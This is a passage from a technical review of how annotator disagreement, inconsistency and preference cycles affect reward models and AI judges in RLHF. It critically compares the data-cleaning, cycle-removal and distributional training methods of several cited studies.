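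A small gap would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that annotators don't care which answer they get or that half strongly prefer one and half the other. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's scores directly. The gap between its scores for the two answers averaged 1.57 points where annotators agreed on the better answer and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. Where some annotators significantly preferred each answer, it averaged 1.34, closer to the gap for a clear preference than for a tie.

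Keeping every label therefore isn't enough to make an ordinary reward model show where people disagree. Models that predict a range of scores for each answer did better, with AUROCs of up to 0.648. Majority voting didn't measurably reduce accuracy here, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will see no reason to avoid it.

AI judges hide these divisions too. With a standard judging prompt, an AI judge picked a winner in 76% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators significantly preferred different answers. It also picked one in 73% of pairs where people agreed on the better answer and 43% where they agreed on a tie. When annotators were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Replacing annotators with an AI judge would make such labels look more consistent without resolving the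 disagreement.

### People who contradict themselves

Zhang and colleagues compared labels from different people, so they could not tell whether an annotator would have given the same label a second time. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for evidence that individual annotators are inconsistent in two existing datasets of ratings.

The first dataset, PRISM, contains about 8,000 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The participants rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100 that the participants did not see.

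The second was *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful).

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

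The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% exaggerates the problem. The 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts. Li and colleagues used a language model to write 11 versions of each request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so two similar prompts could differ in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered only three of the seven pairs equivalent. One of the other four consists of a question about how a school records grades, rated 28 on average, and one about the personal details it keeps on pupils, rated 51. Someone who rates these prompts 20 points apart has noticed a real difference but still counts towards the 35.7%.

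On the three equivalent pairs, 71% of people rated the two requests within 15 points of each other, and 17% rated them more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. The average ratings of these two requests also differed by 15 points, so the wording affected many people in the same direction. Adding more annotators does not average out such a shift.

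The PRISM figure is uncertain for a different reason. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues apply the same similarity threshold to a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs and find that 54.9% are inconsistent. This pool may include different answers to the same prompt, which people have good reason to rate differently. The paper also says the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which fits the wider pool much better than the 683 pairs.

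### Ratings with no preference behind them

The clearest cases are 44 pairs of ratings from PRISM in which the same person scored identical answers from the same language model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these pairs using the survey-research idea of a non-attitude, an answer someone gives just to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again.

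| Classification | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement problem | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

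In the second group, unlike the first, the annotator may have had good reasons for both choices. A neutral reply about a controversial celebrity can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a rating carries some information. They think that if an annotator prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference for A, which is also how the Bradley–Terry model would treat it.

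The table includes only ratings that conflicted, so it does not show that 57% of all ratings are meaningless. It also relies on the researchers' judgement. They classified a conflict as a non-attitude if they could think of no plausible preference about the content. It is therefore unsurprising that all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar small talk were classified this way. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently.

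Some of the conflicts may also have simpler explanations. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two answers from the same language model together. A model can easily produce the same short greeting twice, so some of the 44 pairs may come from a single screen rather than separate occasions. In four of the nine published examples, one of the scores is exactly 50, perhaps because the participant left the slider in the middle. The earlier conversation could also matter, since "You're welcome!" is a better reply after good advice than after bad advice.

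Still, some people do give ratings without having a preference. In a comparison task, they would in effect choose at random. Ghafouri and colleagues expect this to be less common when one answer is clearly better, and more common when annotators have to judge something abstract or unfamiliar, such as political neutrality.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are filtered out

If some labels carry no preference, it seems sensible to remove the people who produce them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect on PluriHarms. Nobody had rated the same prompt twice, so they needed an indirect measure of inconsistency. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

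$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of her ratings drawn at random}}.$$

A ratio well below 1 means that an annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly. If the ratio is near 1, her ratings vary as much within a theme as they do in general, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

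Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the rest, so keeping only this half would raise the average rating by about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated panels of five annotators, which classified a prompt as harmful if most members rated it above 50. According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the classification of 18.6% of prompts. But the appendix reports that keeping only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11, and the abstract's figure appears to add the two counts together.

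The filter clearly raises harm ratings. This can happen even if the people it removes have no preferences, because someone who moves the slider at random averages about 50. If everyone else averages more than that, removing the random rater raises the average and makes it more accurate.

But the filter may also remove people with considered views. Suppose someone rates five prompts about self-harm at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from a request for help to a request for instructions. If her other ratings are similarly spread out, her ratio is about 1, even though she might give the same ratings a year later. Another person gives all five prompts an 80 because the subject worries him. His ratio is 0, so the filter would keep him and remove her.

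Only repeated ratings could show which explanation is right. Ghafouri and colleagues do not settle whether the filter would improve a reward model. They could not use age, education, politics or personality to predict which annotators would be inconsistent, so a developer can't avoid the problem by screening annotators on these traits.

### Who the annotators are and what they are asked

Li and colleagues used the PluriHarms ratings to test whether people who want different things can be identified by their backgrounds. People who had seen more abuse online or used social media more often gave higher harm ratings, while participants who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones. But personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, while features of the prompts explained 27%.

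A developer who records age, gender and politics will still miss most of the differences between annotators. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted an individual's ratings better after adapting to that person's earlier judgements. Adapting this way requires knowing who gave each rating, but not which group the person belongs to.

People agree more about some goals than others. Before their conversations, Kirk and colleagues asked the PRISM participants how important various qualities were in a language model. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. Whether the model shared their values averaged 54, and those ratings were much more spread out. These stated priorities were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for choosing particular answers, so it would be risky to infer what an annotator wants from a questionnaire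 alone.

People who want the same thing may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third suggesting something practical to do. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating the question would not reveal this, because each annotator would keep her own interpretation.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed experimentally that the question annotators are asked affects their preferences. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination. Someone could prefer the clip in which the vehicle collected more points or the one in which it made better decisions given where it was. These standards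 sometimes favour different clips, even when everyone knows the value of every coin.

The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one standard: displaying the relevant totals, training participants to apply the standard, and changing only the wording of the question. Displaying the totals and training participants both worked well, although participants did not always follow their training on a new task, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some cases.

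The experiments involved sequences of decisions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the standards they studied usually coincide when people judge a single chatbot answer. But the broader point probably applies there too. Annotators with the same values will still disagree if half of them answer one question and half answer another. Clearer instructions would remove this disagreement, whereas voting would only choose the more common interpretation.

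### Different conflicts need different treatment

Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair favour answer A over answer B. This could be because 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, or because everyone leans slightly towards A and chooses it 60% of the time. In both cases, two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time. The labels look the same, and so does the reward model that a developer trains on them.

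Only repeat labels distinguish the two populations. When asked again, everyone in the first population makes the same choice as before, but only 52% of people in the second do.

A majority vote for A overrules two fifths of the first population, and asking more people won't change that. The developer has to either decide whose preference the language model should follow or keep the disagreement in the data. In the second population, a majority vote for A overrules nobody's settled preference, but it still makes the preference look stronger than it is. More labels help there because they measure the slight lean towards A more precisely.

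Real datasets contain a mixture of both. Some people also have no preference, and if the developer can identify them, it can remove their labels without losing anyone's view. If someone's choice changes with the wording of the task, the developer should improve the wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough to judge an individual's consistency. At that rate, MultiPref's annotators, who labelled about 225 pairs each, would see 11 to 18 repeats, and HelpSteer2's, who labelled about 75, would see only four to six. Four to six would be too few to judge individuals, but pooling the repeats across annotators could still show how much of the disagreement comes from people changing their minds.

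### From disagreement to cycles

An annotator whose opinions vary between viewings can produce cyclic labels by chance. Suppose she values three answers at 70, 60 and 50 points on average, but her opinion of each varies normally with a standard deviation of 15 points. If she forms a fresh opinion of both answers for every comparison, her three labels form a cycle about 16% of the time. Labels derived from one rating per answer cannot form a cycle, so the inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms do not translate directly into a rate of cyclic labels.

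Disagreement between people can also produce cycles, but disagreement about length, the most common cause in Zhang and colleagues' table, is not enough for a Condorcet cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed that if everyone has an ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it, the majority preferences of an odd number of annotators cannot form a cycle. Cycles can still occur when different people label different pairs. For a Condorcet cycle, annotators would have to disagree about more than one quality, such as length and format. This seems to happen, since many of the coded pairs had several causes of disagreement, but HelpSteer2 has only two answers per prompt, so it cannot be used to check whether cycles result.

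Jahan and colleagues counted three-way cycles in AI judges' verdicts on answers to the same question. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These figures don't show how often human annotators would produce cycles on the same questions.

Some developers assume that annotator disagreement and preference cycles are connected. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a system for preparing preference data, names three common sources of cycles: near-ties between answers that differ mainly in style, subjective tasks with several defensible best answers, and annotator groups with conflicting preferences. It presents these as a general observation and does not count how often each occurs. When labels form a cycle that contradicts a reward model the developers trust, the system corrects those labels or gives them less weight. This makes sense for near-ties, but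 in the other two cases the labels may be exactly what the annotators meant.

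## What happened when preference data were cleaned

Developers have good reasons to clean preference data, since some labels express no preference at all and later training magnifies any errors that remain. An ordinary reward model can't learn which way a cycle runs anyway, so removing the cycle seems to lose little information.

Cleaning is also cheap. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) estimates that GPT-4o could check the roughly 160,000 training pairs in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, for about $350.

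*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes cleaning on a much larger scale. Its developers started with 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, annotators checked labels under strict rules that required them, for example, to look up facts with a search engine and have code run before judging it. AI judges then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The developers trained a reward model on the results, and the system collected more pairs like those the model still got wrong. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and AI judges processed the remaining millions without human help.

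The version built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3 on seven reward-model benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. On a benchmark of real human preferences, the new model scored 70.6 and the earlier one 64.2. Newer base models and the amount of data may explain part of the gain, but the developers' own experiments indicate that curation also contributed. An annotator who looks up a fact can also overrule a majority that missed an error, which voting alone cannot do.

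The automatic stage handles cycles less carefully. It keeps a pair without further checks if the best reward model predicts the label with high confidence. But a model that assigns each response a single score must contradict at least one label in every cycle, so a mismatch can't show whether that label is a mistake or an accurate record of what someone wanted.

### How cycle removal works

Suppose an AI judge compares four answers and prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D, C to D, and D to A. *Voting with the Graph* removes the contradiction in four steps:

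1. Draw an arrow for each verdict, from the better answer to the worse. A tie produces no arrow.
2. Find an ordering that contradicts few of the arrows. An answer with no losses goes to the front and an answer with no wins to the back. If there is neither, the answer with the most wins minus losses goes next at the front. The procedure then repeats with the remaining answers.
3. Delete every arrow that contradicts the ordering.
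4. Score each answer by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

Here, every answer has at least one win and one loss, and A and B are tied at two wins and one loss each. If the procedure picks A first, the ordering becomes A, B, C, D, and only the verdict for D over A contradicts it. Deleting that verdict changes the scores from 1, 1, −1 and −1 to 2, 1, −1 and −2, so A now ranks above B and C above D. If the procedure had picked B first, it would have deleted two verdicts, including A over B, so this shortcut doesn't always find the smallest deletion.

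The reason for deleting D over A is that it takes part in two three-way cycles, while no other verdict takes part in more than one. The paper generalises this by assuming that the answers have a true ranking and that each verdict is right with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. A wrong verdict that reverses two answers $d$ places apart then forms about

$$(d-1)\,p^2$$

three-way cycles with the answers between them. A correct verdict among $n$ answers forms at most about $(n-2)\,p(1-p)$. With ten answers and a judge that is right 90% of the time, a verdict that puts the worst answer above the best closes about 6.5 cycles, and a correct verdict at most 0.7.

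The method is therefore good at finding glaring errors in large sets of answers, but much weaker in small sets. If a judge makes one mistake among four answers, it could be in any of six verdicts. Three of these compare neighbours in the ranking, and getting one of them wrong creates no cycle. An error in either of two others creates a single cycle of three answers, in which each verdict is equally suspect, so the deletion is a guess. The mistake is clearly identifiable only when the worst answer beats the best.

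In the paper's simulations with eight to 12 answers, 85% of the deleted verdicts were wrong. With four answers and the same assumptions, including that every cycle comes from chance, the share is lower. If 7% of sets contain a cycle, and a filter deletes as few verdicts as possible and breaks ties at random, about 55% of the verdicts it deletes are wrong and the rest are correct. That is still far better than deleting verdicts at random, when only about 2.5% of those deleted would be wrong.

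These simulations are built on the assumption that cycles are errors, so they can't be evidence for it. According to the appendix, answers may excel in different ways and produce real cycles, in which case the method may remove valid preferences. This is a practical concern because the main judging prompt lists five criteria for the judge to weigh, including factual accuracy and the handling of ambiguity, and weighing several qualities can produce systematic cycles.

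### What deletion added in training

*Voting with the Graph* introduces Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), a method for training language models directly on an AI judge's verdicts, without human labels. Current judges regularly produce cycles. In sets of four answers from a standard test, GPT-5.2 produced a cycle 5.0% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 8.2%, compared with the 62.5% expected from random verdicts.

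In the main experiment, the team trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, Qwen3-32B compared every pair, and TCR turned the verdicts into rewards. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so only the relative rewards within a group matter. GPT-4.1 then judged the finished models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The table gives the average win rate and standard deviation over five training runs:

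| How the rewards were calculated | Verdicts deleted or changed | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | None | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Elo, a rating system from chess | None | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | None | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Random deletion | One random verdict per cycle until none remain | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Random reversal | The same, but verdicts are reversed | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | Those that contradict the ordering | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

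The untrained model scored 49.1. TCR scored highest, but its 0.9-point lead over Elo has a standard error of about 0.7, so it could easily be due to chance. Elsewhere, the paper reports scores about one point lower for both methods with the same judging prompt, 51.8 for TCR and 51.0 for Elo.

The most useful comparison is with HodgeRank, which keeps the ranking part of the Hodge decomposition and ignores the cyclic part. When the judge has compared every pair, HodgeRank's score for each answer is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of answers. TCR uses the same score after its deletions, and GRPO removes the difference in scale. The two methods therefore give identical rewards whenever the verdicts contain no cycle, so the gap between them comes from the deletions. That gap is 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.7.

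HodgeRank and the win rate should also give the same rewards, except perhaps when there are ties, but their results differ by 0.9 points. Unless the treatment of ties has a large effect, a difference of this size can arise by chance.

TCR had the best score on five of seven measures, both in this experiment and in another with Qwen3-8B. That consistency is some evidence that TCR works, although several of the measures overlap and the seven-measure comparison did not include HodgeRank.

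Changing the prompt had a similar effect to deleting verdicts. Two of the judging prompts were almost the same, but the first instructed the judge to find a winner if possible and the second to declare a tie when in doubt. Switching to the second prompt reduced the share of sets with a cycle from 5.7% to 2.3% and raised the Elo-trained model's score from 50.6 to 52.0, slightly above TCR's 51.4 with the first prompt. These differences are uncertain too, but a developer worried about cycles could try allowing ties before deleting anything.

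The cautious prompt doesn't show what causes the cycles, however. It instructed the judge to declare a tie if two answers were close in quality, which would prevent chance cycles, but also if both were reasonable and focused on different aspects, which would prevent systematic ones.

The paper also argues that cycles come from random uncertainty, on the grounds that reversing verdicts worked worse than deleting them. But the reversal method picked a verdict at random from each cycle. In a cycle of three, this reverses a correct verdict two times out of three if one is wrong, and every time if all are accurate. Reversal should do badly in either case, and it scored only 0.6 points below random deletion.

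### Combining several judges

In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested cycle removal on tasks whose outcomes can be checked. When GPT-4o compared ten answers to each problem, its verdicts contained a cycle for 64% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 38% of the mathematics problems in MATH. Some cycles are unavoidable because two programs that pass all the tests are equally correct, so a judge that must choose between them has little basis for choosing.

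Their method adds up the verdicts of several AI judges, removes cycles with the same shortcut as TCR, and ranks the answers. In one experiment, three small models (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B) chose among ten answers written by the much larger Qwen2-72B:

| How the answer was chosen | HumanEval | MATH | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 57.9% | 72.8% | 51.3% |
| Three judges, cycles kept | 69.3% | 74.3% | 54.9% |
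| Three judges, cycles removed | 70.7% | 75.6% | 56.1% |

Most of the improvement came from combining the judges. Removing cycles added 1.5 percentage points on HumanEval, or two or three more correct programs across its 164 problems. But it improved results on all five tests, both for the combined judges and for each of the four judges that Hu and colleagues tried separately. The largest gain was for Qwen2-72B judging its own programs, where the share of correct choices rose from 61.0% to 68.9%.

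This is better evidence for cycle removal than the Arena-Hard scores, because four of the five tests have definite answers. For example, whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on an AI judge's rating.

Part of the gain may come from how the method ranks answers. It scores each answer by how many others can be reached from it by following the arrows. In a cycle, each answer can reach all the others, so they all tie, and the method breaks ties by an arbitrary fixed order. If ten answers are perfectly ordered except for a single verdict that the last one beats the first, all ten tie. If the version that kept cycles used the same ranking rule, removing cycles would help a great deal simply because the rule can't handle them. Ranking answers by their number of wins would have avoided the problem without deleting any verdicts.

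Hu and colleagues also prove that their method recovers the true order with high probability if there are enough judges. The proof assumes that a true order without cycles exists and that each judge reverses each preference independently with a probability below one half. The guarantee is weak for small panels. With ten fully ordered answers and a 10% error rate, it takes about 94 judges to guarantee a 95% chance of success, and with three judges the formula guarantees nothing. The method may do much better in practice than this bound suggests, but judges trained on similar data will share some errors, which violates the assumption of independence.

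### Whether the deleted verdicts were noise

Hu and colleagues found that removing cycles improved results across their tests. They conclude from this that most of the cycles are noise rather than meaningful violations of transitivity, but that conclusion doesn't follow from the scores.

Wrong verdicts may not be random. A model can make the same mistake consistently, as DeepSeek-R1 14B did when it misplaced Denver, and deleting the cycles that result could improve the ranking just as much as deleting random errors. A better score on a task with correct answers therefore suggests that some of the deleted verdicts were wrong, but it does not show why they were wrong.

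The score is even less informative on questions of taste. If a developer deletes one side of the cycle produced by the three equal groups of annotators who care about accuracy, clarity and brevity, training will favour one of the three answers. Each answer has the same number of supporters, so an evaluator that measures average approval will find the result no worse than before. The average would also stay about the same if the cycle had come from a wavering judge comparing three near-equal answers, so the score can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

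Choosing one answer also requires breaking the cycle somehow, so a method that does this sensibly will outperform one that fails on cycles. That is a good reason to use the method when a developer needs a single winner, but it doesn't justify removing the verdicts from the dataset.

Researchers could find out how many of the deleted verdicts were noise by asking the judge to make the same comparisons again. On tasks with correct answers, they could also tell which of the verdicts that stayed the same were wrong.

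### Thirteen cleaning methods on ordinary preference data

Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. The methods evaluate each label on its own and don't check for cycles, so the results show what happens when developers remove suspicious labels in general.

The benchmark uses four datasets. Anthropic-HH and HelpSteer2 contain human judgements, UltraFeedback contains ratings by GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns harmful requests, combines human and AI annotation. For each dataset and method, Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B on the chosen answers and then applied direct preference optimization. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the finished models' answers.

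Some of the methods rely on a committee of six public reward models, each of which objects to a label if it gives the rejected answer the higher score. Others use GPT-4o as a judge. The reward-gap method trains eight models on the dataset itself and targets a fixed percentage of the labels that those models support least. Two more methods ignore the labels and select prompts for their complexity or variety. The table gives the average reward for a selection:

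| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of the committee objects | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip if most of the committee objects | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if the whole committee objects | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove if GPT-4o objects | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
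| Remove labels with the smallest reward gaps | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Keep only the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing labels that most of the committee objected to was the only method that raised the average reward on all four datasets. When tested with eight training algorithms across four datasets, it raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases. The worse of the two exceptions was the CPO algorithm on HelpSteer2, where the reward fell from 6.92 to 4.31.

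With four other base models, the method improved the reward every time on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered it in five of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The method may have helped less on HelpSteer2 because its developers had already filtered it heavily. HelpSteer2 is also much smaller, with fewer than 9,000 training pairs, so each removal loses a larger share of the data.

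Cleaning in general was much less reliable. Of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, 30 produced a lower average reward than the uncleaned data. On UltraFeedback, ten of the 13 methods did worse than no cleaning. At least by this measure, a developer who picks a plausible cleaning method without testing it is about as likely to make the results worse as to improve them.

Removing suspicious labels usually worked better than flipping them. Five of the methods had both a removal and a flipping version, and removal gave the higher reward in 16 of 20 comparisons. This makes sense if many of the suspicious labels are not simply reversed. Flipping a correct label makes it wrong, and if neither answer was good, the flipped label is still misleading because it marks the other one as better.

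Removing only the labels that all six models disagreed with from PKU-SafeRLHF cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing every label that most of them disagreed with, including the unanimous cases, raised it to 8.48. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the committee finds errors. If unanimous disagreement marked the clearest errors, removing those labels should have helped. Training runs may vary a lot, or the removal may have made the mix of prompts worse, but the averages don't show which.

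### Why removing labels helped

Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 examples that the committee would have removed and 50 that it would have kept. Many of those it would have removed had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without information about the products. The answers to these prompts tended to be generic or invented. Removing such a pair is sensible even if its label is correct, because a model can learn little from it.

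Results from methods that use only prompts support this explanation. Keeping the 6,000 most complex prompts removes more than 90% of Anthropic-HH without checking any labels, yet it raised the average reward from 6.00 to 6.72, more than half the gain from the committee's best method. Much of the benefit of cleaning may therefore come from better prompts rather than from removing wrong labels. If so, a developer could get that benefit by filtering prompts, which would not single out annotators with unusual preferences. But filtering prompts can be unfair too if some groups of users tend to write shorter or simpler ones.

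Yeh and Li looked at Anthropic-HH examples on which the committee and GPT-4o disagreed, and found that the two answers were usually of similar quality and sometimes both suggested harmful behaviour. GPT-4o had to choose one, so it kept the recorded label about half the time. The six reward models tended to split, which made removal more likely. A split can therefore help identify pairs in which both answers are bad, but it might also occur when two good answers suit different people.

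The reward-gap method has a similar ambiguity. Yeh and Li take it from a 2024 paper by Wang and others (not the HelpSteer2 team), which found that a significant proportion of labels contradicted reward models trained on the same dataset. Such a label may be a mistake, or it may come from an annotator who consistently wants something different from most others, since a reward model learns the general pattern of its dataset. The method removes a percentage of labels chosen in advance, however many are wrong. On UltraFeedback, the reward fell steadily as that percentage rose, from 3.99 with 10% removed to 3.73 with 40%.

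Experiments with artificial errors avoid this ambiguity. Gao and colleagues, whose 2024 work Yeh and Li cite, deliberately added noise to preference data to study its effect. Because the researchers in such an experiment know which labels they corrupted, they can count how many a filter catches. For natural disagreements, researchers usually have no such record to check against. Yeh and Li say their benchmark can't measure how many unreliable labels a method finds, or how many good ones it removes by mistake.

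### What the evaluators can miss

All the training results in these experiments depend on evaluation by reward models or AI judges, which may favour the same answers as the cleaning method.

Yeh and Li tried to prevent this by scoring the results with a reward model that was not on the committee, and then with two more. All three generally gave better scores when a majority of the committee decided which labels to remove. But many reward models are not independent of each other. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench, a popular ranking of reward models, use the same base model or very similar training data. Yeh and Li chose their committee from the top of that ranking. If the committee and the evaluators score answers similarly, removing labels that the committee disagrees with will produce answers that the evaluators score highly, whether or not people prefer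 them.

The evaluators also disagreed in places. GPT-4o compared the answers of models trained on cleaned and uncleaned UltraFeedback data, and all 13 cleaned versions won or tied at least 58% of the time. The main reward model scored ten of them lower than the uncleaned version, and one of the additional reward models scored all 13 lower. This is partly because a tie counts as a success for the cleaned version. If two models are equally good and tie on 20% of prompts, each wins or ties 60% of the time, so a rate somewhat above 50% doesn't show an improvement.

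GPT-4o's instructions also favour detailed answers, since they list level of detail as a rating criterion alongside harmlessness and helpfulness. People often disagree about this: length and detail were the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined. If cleaning removed the labels of people who prefer brief answers, the resulting model might write longer ones, and GPT-4o could rate that as an improvement. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o with human judgements on 50 Anthropic-HH examples and reported high agreement. This makes its ratings more credible on average, but 50 examples are too few to show whether it agrees equally well with different groups of people.

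An average can hide a large loss for a minority. Suppose 60% of people want short answers and 40% want long ones:

| | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers given | 60% | 98% |
| People who want short answers get one | 60% | 98% |
| People who want long answers get one | 40% | 2% |
| Average share who get what they want | 52% | 60% |

The average improves even though people in the minority now almost never get the kind of answer they want. Scores from a reward model that prefers short answers would also show an improvement, as would a survey of real users that gave only the overall result. Human evaluation would reveal the minority's loss only if the results were broken down by what the evaluators want.

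These experiments do not establish whether cleaning harmed people with minority preferences, since the published averages are compatible with either possibility. There is still reason for concern, because Yeh and Li themselves warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, and the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' reward models barely changed when dissenting labels were lost.

Average benchmark scores can't show overconfidence either. If a benchmark only checks which answer the reward model scores higher, its results won't change when cleaning widens the gap between the two answers' scores. To detect overconfidence, a developer needs several labels per pair. If the model predicts that 80% of people prefer an answer, about 80% of the annotators who judged such pairs should have chosen it.

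A researcher could clean part of MultiPref or the unfiltered HelpSteer2, train one reward model on the cleaned labels and another on all the labels in that part, and test both on unfiltered labels from individual annotators. Comparing the results separately for annotators who usually agree with the majority and those who often dissent would show whether cleaning made the reward model less accurate for the dissenters.

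## Training methods that keep conflicting labels

A developer who keeps conflicting labels needs a training method that can use them. Several methods exist, and those that preserve more of the conflict generally need more informative labels:

| Method | What it preserves | What the labels must include |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares as training targets | How the votes on each pair split | Several labels per pair |
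| A distribution of rewards for each answer | How much people differ over an answer | Several graded labels per pair |
| Separate rewards for annotators or groups | Who wanted what | A record of who gave each label |
| Scores for pairs of answers | The direction of cycles | Comparisons that form closed loops |

### Training on vote shares

Suppose three of five annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Instead of recording a win for A, the developer can record the share, 0.6, and train the reward model with the loss

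$$\mathcal{L} = -0.6\,\log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - 0.4\,\log \sigma(r_B - r_A).$$

The 0.6 is a soft target, whereas a majority label gives a hard target of 1. The loss is smallest when the model gives A a 60% chance of winning, which requires a score gap of 0.41. With a majority label, the loss would keep only the first term, without the factor of 0.6, and training on this pair would keep pushing the scores apart.

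The soft-target loss is one fifth of the total loss for five separate labels, so both train the model toward the same prediction for this pair. The two approaches differ only when some pairs have more votes than others. A 3–2 vote and a 60–40 vote give the same soft target, although 100 votes are much better evidence than five. Multiplying each pair's loss by its number of votes corrects this.

A share based on five votes is noisy. Even if 60% of people prefer A, five annotators will be unanimous about 9% of the time, making the target 1 or 0. Over many similar pairs, these errors cancel because the average target is still 0.6. Majority labels do not average to 0.6, because they favour A 68% of the time.

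Zhang and colleagues found that training on all labels reduced overconfidence about ties. On MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, the model trained on majority labels assigned an average probability of 66% to the answer it scored higher. The average fell to 58% for the model trained on all labels.

Soft targets preserve the degree of confidence in a preference, but they don't record whether 40% of people firmly prefer B or everyone wavers. An ordinary reward model also can't learn the direction of a cycle from them. For the three equal groups who care about accuracy, clarity and brevity, the best fit predicts 50% for each pair instead of two thirds. Its average loss per pair is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that matched the vote shares. If each pair has many votes, a persistent gap like this can be a sign that single scores don't fit the preferences, although an undertrained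 model would also produce one.

### Rewards as distributions

To distinguish pairs on which people are indifferent from pairs on which they are divided, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\tau$ for each answer. The standard deviation describes how much the reward varies from person to person. If rewards are normally distributed, the difference between two answers is too:

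$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \tau_A^2 + \tau_B^2 - 2\rho\,\tau_A\tau_B\big).$$

The correlation $\rho$ reflects that someone who likes one answer will probably like a similar one. During training, Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. They counted a difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training on all annotators' labels adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each kind of label is close to the actual share.

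For example, if two answers have the same mean and $\rho$ is zero, the model predicts these labels:

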